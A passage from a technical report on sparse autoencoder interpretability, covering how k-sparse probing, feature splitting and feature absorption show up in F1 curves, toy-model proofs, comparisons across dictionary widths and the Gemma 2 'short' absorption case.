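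A flat curve can therefore mean two different things, distinguishable by the curve's height. For N, F1 is flat because one latent does nearly as well as several could. With 64 equal pieces, F1 is flat and close to zero, so it helps to require a minimum F1 before reading a flat curve as "no split". *Tree SAE* (Cao et al., 2026) uses a minimum of 0.4. Applied to the score at which the count stops, that minimum would flag every case in this model with 44 or more pieces, but not a split into 30, where the count stops at 15 with an F1 of 0.67. Those cases require comparing the score with the dense probe's and asking what accounts for the gap.

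If F1 is low at every k, the concept may have split finely, but it's also possible that the SAE has no latents for it or that the model doesn't represent it linearly. If the dense probe also does poorly, the problem is in the model or the labels. Otherwise, raising k further can show whether F1 eventually climbs. In the earlier study of neurons, probes for false statements kept improving until they used about 1,000 neurons. A rule based on the gain from one added neuron at a time would probably have missed most of that improvement.

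The rule can handle Makelov and colleagues' example from GPT-2 small, where a property concerning the position of names was spread over at least ten latents. Ten equal and clean pieces would raise F1 in steps that shrink from 0.15 to 0.05, all above the threshold. But those latents had no recognisable theme, so even a correct count of ten would not show how they divide the property.

### Latents that duplicate each other

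The opposite problem occurs when several latents cover the same cases. If two latents are active on exactly the same L tokens, the second adds nothing to F1 and isn't counted, however strongly it responds to the concept. Gurnee and colleagues list this as a weakness of sparse probing, which searches for the smallest adequate set of neurons and can leave out important ones that are redundant in the dataset.

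The redundancy may also be an artifact of the dataset. One latent might be active on lower-case l in ordinary prose and another on lower-case l in code. If every test token appears in the same kind of prompt, both latents could be active on all the test tokens and look like duplicates, even though they are active on different occurrences of the letter in real text.

To find duplicates that the F1 curve misses, Gurnee and colleagues suggest iterative pruning, which means removing the latents that the probe chose, selecting again from the rest, and repeating until the score falls. If a second set of latents does nearly as well as the first, the concept has more latents than the curve indicated. Someone monitoring the concept can ignore a true duplicate, but someone trying to remove the concept from the model's activations can't, because the duplicate would still be there after the first latent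 was set to zero.

### Steps without a split

If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, that latent helps predict the label. Gurnee and colleagues describe three arrangements in which a probe scores poorly at k = 1 and well at higher k, but only one of them resembles a split.

In the first, the concept is a *union* of narrower ones. When the researchers probed for whether a name belongs to an athlete, they found separate neurons for athletes in different sports. Together these cover the label, just as the lower-case and upper-case latents cover L. But the model may never have had a feature for athletes in general. When the researchers computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons responded to a whole sport, including its vocabulary as well as its players. The apparent hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada. Several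 other concepts thus happened to cover the "athlete" label, and the F1 curve would look the same if a real athlete feature had split.

In the second arrangement, the concept is a *conjunction*, meaning that several conditions must hold at once. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players. They had found individual neurons related to gender and to whether a person is alive, and they suggest that a model would more naturally combine such neurons with a soccer neuron than dedicate one neuron to the whole description.

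In a constructed group of 1,000 people, half are alive, half are women and a fifth play soccer, all independently, so 50 are living women who play soccer. A soccer latent alone is active on 200 people, including all 50, so its F1 for identifying them is 0.40. Requiring the latent for women as well leaves 100 people and raises F1 to 0.67, and also requiring the latent for being alive raises it to 1. Both increases are large, even though no feature has split.

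The third arrangement is *superposition*, in which each neuron responds to several unrelated things and only the combination is specific. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that were active on the compound word "social security" and mostly inactive when either word was paired with a different one. Each neuron was also active on many unrelated phrases, in some cases more strongly than on "social security". But these phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. SAEs are supposed to undo this kind of mixing, but they don't always succeed, so superposition remains a possible explanation for a step.

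Three measurements help to distinguish these cases:

| What the latents have in common | Latents active on one positive | Added latent mainly raises | F1 of "any of them is active" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each covers part of the label | usually one | recall | rises |
| Each is a condition that must hold | all | precision | falls |
| Each also responds to unrelated things | all or most | precision | falls |

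The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to look at precision and recall separately instead of only at F1. When latents cover different parts of a label, each added latent detects cases that the earlier ones missed, so recall rises. In a conjunction or in superposition, the first latent already detects most of the cases along with many false positives, and each added latent mainly removes false positives. All the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words had higher recall than precision, which fits the second pattern.

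Co-activation, meaning how often the latents are active on the same positive example, gives a second check. Each athlete activated only one of the sport neurons, whereas "social security" activated all three of its neurons. Co-activation can distinguish a union from superposition, but not a conjunction from superposition, because a positive example activates every latent in both a conjunction and superposition. Distinguishing those two requires checking what activates each latent in ordinary text. In a conjunction, each latent should have a clear meaning of its own, such as "soccer", while in superposition it should respond to many unrelated things. The difference is a matter of judgement when a latent has one clear meaning and some stray activity.

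Co-activation has other limits. Pieces of a real split can overlap, as letters and digits did with readable text in the base64 example. If the labels apply to whole passages, an article about several sports will activate several sport latents, and a union will look like a conjunction. The check also covers one layer at a time, but models can build up a concept over several. Frequent co-activation also doesn't mean that two latents share an idea. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 37 of the pairs, a short rule written by a language model described the shared tokens well on held-out tests. Six pairs had no describable pattern, including some that were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

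The third check is to replace the refitted probe with a union, which marks a token as positive if any of the chosen latents is active. *A Geometric View* uses this version of the 0.03 rule to select latents for each letter. It starts with the latent whose encoder direction is closest to the dense probe, then adds up to ten more from the 20 closest, each only if it raises the union's F1 by more than 0.03. In the constructed L example, the union's F1 rises from 0.75 to 1, just as the probe's does. In the soccer example, adding the latent for women marks all 600 people who are women or play soccer, and F1 falls from 0.40 to 0.15. A union also gains nothing from latents that a probe would give a negative weight. It is a stricter test, though, because a little stray activity in one latent can lower F1 a lot.

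Such conjunctions occur in SAEs. For the concept "starts with a given letter and has a leading space", the same paper compared the best single latent with the overlap of two latents, one for the letter and one for leading spaces. In four of the five SAEs it examined in detail, the best single latent had an F1 between 0.31 and 0.47, while the overlap had an F1 between 0.53 and 0.71. A probe for that concept would very likely show a large step in F1 at k = 2 even though no feature had split.

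### When one latent cannot be enough

The shape of the data can also force several latents to share a concept. A ReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the model's activations exceeds some value, so the activations that turn it on all lie on one side of a flat boundary. *A Geometric View* treats a concept as the set of examples that have it, and examines whether any latent could be active on exactly those examples. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. For finite sets of examples, a single ReLU latent can pick out a concept only if the hull of the positives and the hull of the negatives do not meet. Several latents that must all be active together can pick out the concept if no negative lies inside the hull of the positives.

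A cluster of examples surrounded by other clusters satisfies the second condition but not the first, because no single boundary can isolate it but several together can enclose it. In an experiment with artificial clusters in a plane, the best single latent for a surrounded cluster reached an F1 of only 0.405, while requiring seven latents together raised it to 0.887. A cluster on the outside needed only one latent in a well-trained SAE. In another SAE, the boundaries were poorly placed, and requiring three latents together raised the F1 for the same outer cluster from 0.475 to 0.996. A concept can therefore need several latents because of its position among its neighbours, or merely because of the dictionary that training happened to produce.

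The number of latents used for a concept also depends partly on the SAE's activation function. In a TopK SAE, competition from other latents helps shape the region where each latent is active, so one TopK latent can sometimes replace several ReLU latents. In experiments on ten image classes and five levels of star rating for review sentences, the best result with a ReLU SAE used several latents for 13 of the 15 concepts. The best result across both types used a single TopK latent for 12 of the 15.

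For images and reviews, the number of latents that gave the best score rose with L0, with average rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82. This seems to conflict with the finding that letters split more at low L0, but the two studies combined latents differently. *A Geometric View* required all the chosen latents to be active, which helps when each is too broad, as latents in dense SAEs tend to be. In sparse SAEs, each latent may cover a different part of the concept, so requiring all of them loses cases. A linear probe can instead add the parts together, so it can show more splitting at low L0 even if fewer latents give the best score when all of them must be active.

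### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

All the checks so far concern one SAE, but splitting is defined as a comparison between two. Chanin and colleagues found the pair of L latents at the narrower of the two SAE widths they studied, and they don't trace the pair back to a single L latent in a smaller dictionary. Their evidence is that two latents share the concept. It is reasonable to infer from this pattern that a single L latent would appear at some smaller width and then divide. Their counts at different levels of L0 have the same limitation, because they also probed each of those SAEs separately.

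The division may also exist in the language model already. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this for tokens in capital letters. A small model might use one neuron for all of them, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. The general neuron would then be unnecessary. They offer this as a conjecture, not a measurement of those neurons.

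Suppose an SAE has one latent for abbreviations and another for shouting. The model may have the same two features, in which case the SAE represents it faithfully, or it may have a single feature for capitals that the SAE's training split in two. The F1 curve is the same either way. Training a narrower SAE on the same model shows whether the latents merge at a smaller width, but even a merged latent might combine two separate features of the model.

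*A Geometric View* compares SAEs of different widths directly. It uses 36 SAEs from the suite of Karvonen and colleagues, all trained on layer 12 of the same Gemma 2 model. They cover three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and two designs (ReLU and TopK), with six sparsity levels for each combination. The inputs are the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that contain only English letters, apart from an optional leading space.

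For each letter, the study takes the set of tokens that represents the letter in a dictionary of 4,000 latents, which this report calls the letter's region. In a wider dictionary with the same sparsity setting, the study calls a latent a fragment if at least half of the tokens that activate it lie in that region. In a perfectly clean split, a handful of fragments would cover the whole region, with exactly one active on each token. The results for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents are quite different from this.

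| Wider dictionary | Fragments per letter (median) | Share of the region covered | Fragments active per covered token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, L0 of 40 | 579 | 75% | 1.9 |
| TopK, L0 of 160 | 1,922 | 74% | 2.3 |
| TopK, L0 of 640 | 39,400 | 97% | 511 |
| ReLU, L0 of 187 | 117 | 60% | 1.6 |

In the three sparser dictionaries, the fragments miss a quarter or more of the region, and about two are active on each token they cover. So real splitting only loosely fits the definition, in which a broad latent divides into pieces that together cover it and hardly overlap. The measure stops working at an L0 of 640, where more than half of all the latents in the dictionary count as fragments, probably because latents in such a dense SAE are active on so many tokens that half of those tokens easily fall in the region.

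A probe can also miss most of the fragments, since a sweep up to k = 15 can't count 579 of them and most would be too small to register anyway. In the TopK dictionary with an L0 of 40, the main latent for a letter has an average F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.68 in the dictionary of 4,000 latents at the same L0. For a perfectly precise latent, an F1 of 0.4 corresponds to a recall of 0.25. By the formula above, the next latent would need to cover about 2.4% of the letter's tokens to raise F1 by 0.03. A typical letter has about 6,000 tokens, so 2.4% is roughly 140 tokens, far more than a latent for one word and its variants could cover.

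The wide dictionary has no general latent of roughly the right size to represent the whole group alongside the fragments. Among single latents that activate on at least 90% of the tokens the fragments cover, the smallest set of activating tokens was about 11 times as large as the fragments' combined set at an L0 of 40, and about five times as large at an L0 of 160.

The letters' latents also didn't match the letters well to begin with. For each letter and SAE, the study picked the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. That latent was a good match for the letter in only 5% of cases. Most commonly, in 55% of cases, it was active on nearly all of the letter's tokens but also on many others, often ones with the letter in second place. The latent for B, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The feature that splits in a wider dictionary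 may therefore be something like "has a B near the start", rather than the concept that the probe's labels describe.

The latent for a narrower concept also need not be nested inside the latent for a broader one, meaning active on only a subset of its tokens. In one of the SAEs, the most specific latent that covered "tw" was the one for W, because "tw" has a W near the start, even though every token that starts with "tw" also starts with "t". Across all the SAEs, the study compared 58,104 pairs of a narrower and a broader concept, and the chosen latents were properly nested in only 0.8%. In 39% of the pairs, one latent served both concepts. In 29%, each concept had its own latent and neither was contained in the other. Most of the remaining pairs had no suitable latent for the broader concept. Separate latents that were not nested also occurred outside spelling, in 60% of the pairs that matched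 a list of words, such as weekdays, with a broader group, such as words about time. Random subsets of the same size produced this result much less often, so it does not come merely from dividing a concept into smaller groups.

Latents that take over cases from a broad one show the same pattern. In a small TopK dictionary, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and on 306 of them a latent for the letter sequence "st" carried the S direction instead. But that latent was also active on tokens such as "estanding" and "isStatic", which do not start with S. The study found 7,067 latents that took over cases this way, and none was active mostly on tokens where the main latent was also active. Searching for pieces only within the broad latent's tokens would miss them.

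Comparing widths gives much stronger evidence about splitting than a single F1 curve, but the comparison covers only first letters, on isolated tokens, in one layer of one model. The researchers set the cut-offs by hand, including the 70% needed to cover a letter, and checked only some of them for sensitivity. They also point out that separately trained dictionaries need not be nested. Some differences between a narrow SAE and a wide one could come from the training runs rather than the width. In the study's artificial data, changing only the random starting point could substantially change the F1 of the best single latent. Comparing two SAEs of the same width, trained from different starting points, would show how many apparent fragments arise at a fixed width.

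## Why the F1 curve cannot separate absorption from splitting

Splitting and absorption can produce the same F1 curve. In absorption, a more specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this.

### How the penalty silences a latent

Every token for "dog" starts with D, so the parent feature "starts with D" is present whenever the child feature "dog" is. Each active latent adds to the loss, so an SAE with one latent for each feature can lower its loss by activating only the "dog" latent on that word. It can still rebuild the same activation if the "dog" latent's decoder direction includes the "starts with D" direction. If the D latent were active as well, the reconstruction would contain the D direction twice. Training therefore gives the D latent's encoder a negative component along the "dog" direction, which keeps the latent off for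 that word.

Chanin and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known true features. The four features were orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature was either absent or present with a strength of exactly 1, and each activation was the sum of the features present. Feature 0 was present in 25% of activations and each of the others in 5%. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million such activations.

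When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each, with encoder and decoder directions that matched the feature. The researchers then let feature 1 (the child) occur only when feature 0 (the parent) did, keeping it present in 5% of activations and changing nothing else. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but was now active only when the parent was present without the child. The child's latent was active whenever the child was present, and its decoder direction became a combination of the two features' directions. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

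This SAE had a latent available for every feature, and no two feature directions overlapped. So absorption doesn't require superposition or a shortage of latents.

### The proof for two features

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's. The proof considers a family of SAEs with two latents, whose encoder rows $e_1, e_2$ and decoder columns $d_1, d_2$ depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

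$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1 .$$

When $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature, and when $\delta = 1$, the child's latent contains the parent's full direction. The directions are orthogonal and have unit length, so the latent values are easy to compute.

| Features present | Main latent $z_1$ | Child's latent $z_2$ | Reconstruction |
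|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| Parent and child | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is exact in every row, whatever the value of $\delta$, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The sparsity cost does. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is. The expected sum of the two latents' values is

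$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10} ,$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at full absorption. In the toy experiment, $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so the cost falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof compares SAEs within one family of weights. It shows that the absorbed version has a lower loss than the clean one, but not that it has the lowest loss of any SAE, or that training will find it. The evidence for those claims comes from the experiment. The proof also assumes that the SAE has no bias terms, that the latents for other features don't interact with these two, and that the child never occurs without the parent.

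At $\delta = 1$ the column $d_2$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, whereas many training methods keep every decoder column at length one. This simplification does not change the conclusion. With unit-length columns, the child's latent would need a value of $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild the same activation, and the sparsity penalty with the toy rates would be $0.05 \times 1.41 + 0.20 \approx 0.27$. The reduction is smaller, but the penalty still falls throughout the range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$.

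The assumption that every feature has a strength of exactly 1 matters more. In general, the main latent's value is the parent's strength minus $\delta$ times the child's. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow the child to be stronger than the parent. The main latent would then need a negative value on some inputs, which a ReLU cannot output, so absorption would no longer give an exact reconstruction. This is one reason they predict that a large enough SAE, with suitable sparsity, will have latents that match both parent and child.

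A parent usually has many children, and the proof doesn't indicate which of them the main latent will miss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests an answer by constructing an absorbed pattern. In the construction, a parent latent is active on several sub-concepts, with a different strength on each. Scaling down the latent's encoder eventually pushes its weakest activation below the threshold, and a new latent then takes over that sub-concept. The construction shows only that an encoder can produce such a pattern. But it would explain why the exceptions look arbitrary in a list of words, since a reader can't tell from a word how strongly the latent activates on it.

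### Partial absorption

Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a parent whose strength varied around 1. The main latent now often stayed on when the child was present, but only weakly. They call this partial absorption, and give these examples:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Main latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
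| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

If the child's latent has a decoder column of length one, these values imply that it adds the parent's direction with a strength of about 0.78. The main latent makes up the difference, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0.9. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the child's latent supplies slightly too much, so the main latent turns off. A single latent can't adjust the strengths of two features separately, so some correction from the main latent is worth the added sparsity penalty.

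Absorption also occurs when the child sometimes appears alone. In another run, the parent accompanied the child 95% of the time. The main latent had a value of 1.00 when only the parent was present and 0.67 when both were. Here absorption has a price, because whenever the child occurs alone, its latent wrongly adds some of the parent's direction. The proof can be extended to include this price. If the child occurs alone with probability $p_{01}$, the added error is $p_{01}\delta^2$, and the sparsity saving is $\lambda p_{11}\delta$, where $\lambda$ is the sparsity coefficient. Within the same family of weights, the loss is lowest at

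$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}} ,$$

or at 1 if this is larger than 1. Absorption should therefore be stronger when the penalty is higher and when the child rarely occurs alone. This is a rough guide to the trend and wouldn't predict the measured 0.67, since a trained SAE can adjust its other weights too.

Partial absorption may not lower a probe's F1 score. If the main latent is zero on every negative, a logistic regression can put its cut-off between 0 and 0.22 and still find all the positives. If the latent has stray values of 0.3 on some negatives, the probe cannot separate the weak positives from them. How much F1 falls therefore depends on the latent's noise as well as on the degree of absorption.

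### Absorption without an L1 penalty

A BatchTopK autoencoder keeps only the $k \times B$ largest latent values across a batch of $B$ inputs, so $k$ sets the average number of active latents per input. It has no L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained one on 12 orthogonal features. The parent was present 40% of the time, the child in 60% of those cases, and each of the other ten features independently 15% of the time. The parent and child latents again showed a clear absorption pattern. The paper's text says $k$ was 2 and a caption says 12, but 2 is presumably correct, because 12 would not limit the number of active latents if the SAE had one latent per feature.

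The limit of $k = 2$ active latents explains the result. An input contains $0.40 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$ features on average, so an SAE with one clean latent per feature would need more active latents than the limit allows. An absorbed SAE never needs the parent's and child's latents at once, so it needs only $0.40 + 1.50 = 1.90$ on average and, unlike the clean SAE, can reconstruct nearly everything within the limit.

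*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows how sensitive BatchTopK SAEs are to this limit. Its toy data had five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, but no feature implied another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first feature, even though training started from the correct solution. A limit slightly below the true average number of features present is therefore enough to mix correlated features, even without a hierarchy.

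The BatchTopK result therefore shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty, but not that it would persist with a looser limit. At $k = 2.14$ or a little above, the clean and absorbed SAEs could both rebuild the activations almost perfectly, so their reconstruction losses would be nearly equal. Nobody knows the true number of features present in real models, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0, which would put them in the range where reconstruction loss favours absorption.

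Changing the training objective can also prevent absorption, at least in toy data. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares a standard SAE with a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that its first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own. On a toy hierarchy, the standard SAE's parent and child latents had similar decoder directions, a sign of absorption. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features, and its parent latents stayed active whichever child was present.

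### One large child looks like a split

In the first toy experiment, the child accounts for 0.05/0.25, or one fifth, of the parent's occurrences. The researchers did not run a k-sparse probe on this data, but its scores can be calculated. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives for the parent. The main latent is active on 800 of them, the child's latent is active on the other 200, and neither is active on any negative. At $k = 1$ the probe uses the main latent, with precision 1, recall 0.8 and F1 of about 0.89. At $k = 2$ it adds the child's latent and identifies every positive, so F1 is 1. The rise of 0.11 is well above the usual threshold of 0.03, so it meets the rule's criterion for a split.

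A real split can produce exactly the same scores as absorption. If 800 of 1,000 L tokens are in lower case and 200 are in upper case, with one clean latent for each, F1 also goes from 0.89 to 1. The two latents are on and off in the same pattern across the examples as they are under absorption. The probe uses only latent values and labels, and its weights can offset any difference in scale, so no choice of threshold could separate absorption from a real split.

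The checks that distinguish a split from a conjunction or from superposition can't separate absorption from splitting either. In both absorption and splitting, adding the second latent raises recall and leaves precision at 1, the two latents are never active on the same positive, and marking a token as positive when either latent is active gives an F1 of 1. These three checks correctly show that each latent covers part of the label, but they don't show whether the second latent represents part of the concept, such as upper-case L, or something else that happens to imply it, such as a particular word.

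A step like this, with precision unchanged, is still good evidence that the main latent misses a large group of positives that another latent covers. If the main latent had stayed active on all 1,000 positives, F1 would already have been 1 at $k = 1$, and a separate latent for the child would have added nothing. Large absorbing latents occur in practice, such as the one for the letter sequence "st" described earlier.

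### Many small children leave no step

Absorbing latents are often much narrower than that. Chanin and colleagues describe many as roughly token-aligned, meaning each responds to variants of one word, as the "short" latent in Gemma 2 does.

Suppose instead that the main latent is active on 850 of the 1,000 positives, and that 30 absorbing latents cover the remaining 150, with five each. Again no latent is active on a negative. F1 at $k = 1$ is 0.919. By the formula given earlier for the rise in F1, the first absorbing latent adds

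$$\frac{2 \times 0.005}{1.85 \times 1.855} \approx 0.003 ,$$

and each later one adds slightly less. No step comes anywhere near 0.03, so the rule counts one latent and reports no split. Even at $k = 15$, F1 has risen only to 0.958, and the probe needs all 31 latents to find every positive.

The smallest share $p$ of the positives that an added latent must cover to reach the threshold $\tau$, when the latents already chosen have a recall of $r$, is

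$$p = \frac{\tau(1+r)^2}{2 - \tau(1+r)} .$$

With $\tau = 0.03$ and $r = 0.85$, this is about 0.053, so a child must account for more than 5% of the positives to register, which is over 300 tokens for a letter with 6,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 reduces the requirement to 1.7%, or about 100 tokens, which is still far more than a latent for one word covers. A threshold low enough to detect single words would also respond to ordinary noise in the F1 scores.

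The next table compares these constructed cases with three others. In "one latent with gaps", the main latent misses 150 positives, for instance because its activation threshold is too high, and no other latent covers them. In "one large child and 30 small ones", the main latent covers 700 positives, one absorbing latent covers 150, and 30 more cover five each.

| Constructed case | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 2 | F1 at k = 15 | Latents counted |
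|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent active on every positive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Clean split, 800 and 200 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| One large absorbed child | 0.889 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| 30 small absorbed children | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 1 |
| One latent with gaps | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 1 |
| One large child and 30 small ones | 0.824 | 0.919 | 0.956 | 2 |

The last row resembles the real curve for L, with one large step followed by very small ones. That curve is compatible with absorption, so identifying the two L latents as a split requires looking at the text that activates them.

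The fourth and fifth rows would be even harder to tell apart in practice, because the probe might never select the small latents. With L1-penalised selection at a coefficient of 0.01, on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, a latent with a value of 1 on five positives can reduce the average loss by at most 5/2,000, or 0.0025, per unit of weight. The penalty adds 0.01 to the loss per unit, so the weight stays at zero. The latent would need values above 4 to have any chance of selection. Difference of means has a similar problem, because it gives the latent a score of 0.005, and any latent that is slightly more common on positives than on negatives would rank above it.

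Refitting the probe can't recover the missed cases either. When all the selected latents are zero, the logistic regression's output depends only on its constant term, so it is the same for an absorbed positive as for any negative on which those latents are zero. Since almost all negatives are like this, the probe will normally classify the absorbed positives as negative too.

### Looking at the missed positives

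Distinguishing absorption from splitting requires listing the positives on which the main latent is inactive, then checking what they have in common and which other latents are active on them. If the missed L tokens are all in upper case and one latent covers them, the concept has split by case. If they are scattered words, each with its own latent, absorption is more likely. This still needs confirming, because a latent for a word is active on that word whether or not it carries the parent's direction.

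Peng and colleagues give a real example of such a breakdown. They trained SAEs of different widths on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector, and looked for latents that detect the prefix "a". For each longer prefix, the table shows the share of texts with that prefix that a latent detected.

| Width | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
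| 512 | general "a" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | closest to general "a" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | "as" | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 131,072 | general "a" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At a width of 2,048, the latent closest to a general "a" misses most texts for three of the four longer prefixes, and a more specific latent covers each of these groups. Peng and colleagues call this feature splitting. But the decoder directions of the specific latents also contain the general "a" direction, which looks like absorption by Chanin and colleagues' definition. The direction for "ab", for example, is about 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, using latents from the widest SAE as stand-ins for the true features. Both descriptions fit the same latents because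 the missed cases form neat groups, which can be seen as either parts of "a" or exceptions to it.

The general latent returns at a width of 131,072, alongside separate latents for the longer prefixes. Width alone may not explain this, because Peng and colleagues also allowed the widest SAEs 128 active latents per input, compared with 32 at a width of 2,048. When they also gave the smaller SAEs the looser limit, the dip in the general latent's performance disappeared. They conclude that an overly tight sparsity limit may be the main cause, which agrees with the toy results.

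Their breakdown was informative because the missed texts happened to cluster by second letter. If the same number of misses were spread over 30 unrelated words, recall would fall slightly for many prefixes, with no sharp drop for any of them. Finding a gap like that requires checking the latent on individual tokens.

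## Measuring absorption with labels

The best-studied real example of absorption is the word "short" in Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues found it in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on the token "short" (with a leading space), although the dense probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of this word, such as "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

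### Testing the "short" latent

Any latent for the word "short" would be active on "short", so to show absorption, the latent also has to supply the "starts with S" direction. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the dense probe for S, about one fifth of the figure for the main latent, 6510, but its activation is about five times as large. The paper compares the two activations on "short" itself, where latent 6510 is inactive, so the value used for 6510 is presumably its usual activation on other S words. If decoder columns have length one, the amount of the S direction that a latent adds is its activation times this cosine. The two factors of five cancel, so latent 1085 adds about as much of the S direction on "short" as latent 6510 adds on other S words. A low cosine similarity alone therefore doesn't rule out absorption.

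The researchers then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They gave the model the first-letter prompt described earlier, set one latent at a time to zero at the token "short", and measured the effect on the model's answer. They also added back the SAE's reconstruction error, so that the SAE itself didn't change the model's output before any latent was removed. Their measure of the answer was

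$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l ,$$

where $g_l$ is the model's logit for letter $l$ (its raw score before conversion to a probability) and $y$ is the correct letter. Removing latent 1085 changed $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. If the other 25 logits moved together, a fall of 6 would reduce the odds of S against any one of them by a factor of about 400.

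Ablating latent 1085 might also have changed the answer by removing information about which word it is, since a word determines its first letter and later layers might work out the S from the word's identity. To check this, the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder vector and repeated the ablation with what was left. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.12, so the remainder keeps more than 99% of the decoder vector's length, but ablating it no longer had a significant effect. So the small component along the S direction was responsible for the model's answer.

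### From one word to a rate

The absorption rate of Chanin and colleagues automates most of this test and applies it to many tokens for each letter. Every step relies on labels:

1. **Find the main latents.** A k-sparse probe selects one latent for the letter, plus any others that count as splits at the 0.03 threshold. The probe needs the first letter of every training token. Without these labels, someone would have to guess the main latents from the text that activates them, and could easily overlook one. If they found only the lower-case latent for L, every capital L would look like a missed case.
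2. **Collect the missed positives.** These are test tokens that start with the letter, on which all the main latents are inactive and which the dense probe classifies correctly. Without the letter labels, a latent's silence on "short" would look no different from its silence on "table". Without the dense probe, which is itself trained on labels, the information might be missing from the model's activation, and the SAE would not be at fault.
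3. **Ablate the other latents.** The measure $m$ requires the correct letter. Without it, one could still measure how much each latent changes the model's output, but that would pick out any latent that matters for the word, whatever the reason.
4. **Apply two thresholds.** The latent with the largest effect must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the dense probe, and its effect must exceed the next largest by at least 1.0. The first threshold needs the probe's direction, and therefore the labels.
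5. **Divide.** The absorption rate is the number of tokens that pass, divided by the number of positives that the dense probe classifies correctly. Without this denominator, common first letters would seem to have more absorption simply because more tokens start with them.

To avoid running the model again for every latent, the researchers estimate the ablation effects with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path between two inputs. They also save computation by testing at most 200 randomly chosen missed tokens per letter.

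Suppose the dense probe finds 950 tokens that start with S, the main latents miss 300 of them, and 80 of the 200 sampled tokens pass both thresholds. The estimated number of absorbed tokens is 0.4 × 300 = 120, so the absorption rate is 120/950, or about 13%. Absorption would account for 40% of the misses. Reporting both figures is useful because a low rate could mean that the main latents miss few tokens or that they miss many for reasons the test doesn't detect.

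Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. They report that any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 should work about as well, as should any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0. Most of the absorbing latents they detected had cosine similarities between 0.05 and 0.15. Replacing the average incorrect logit in $m$ with the largest incorrect logit gave nearly the same curves for layers 0 to 3, with slightly higher rates.

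The cosine threshold is weak evidence on its own. In the model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, about 11% of random directions would have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The researchers describe the threshold as a filter that takes little compute and avoids unnecessary ablations, so most of the evidence comes from the ablation. The absorption rate also omits the second ablation, which isolated the S direction in latent 1085. For a counted token, the word's identity could therefore have mattered rather than the letter direction, though the "short" result makes this less likely to be the usual explanation.

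### Absorption, precision and recall

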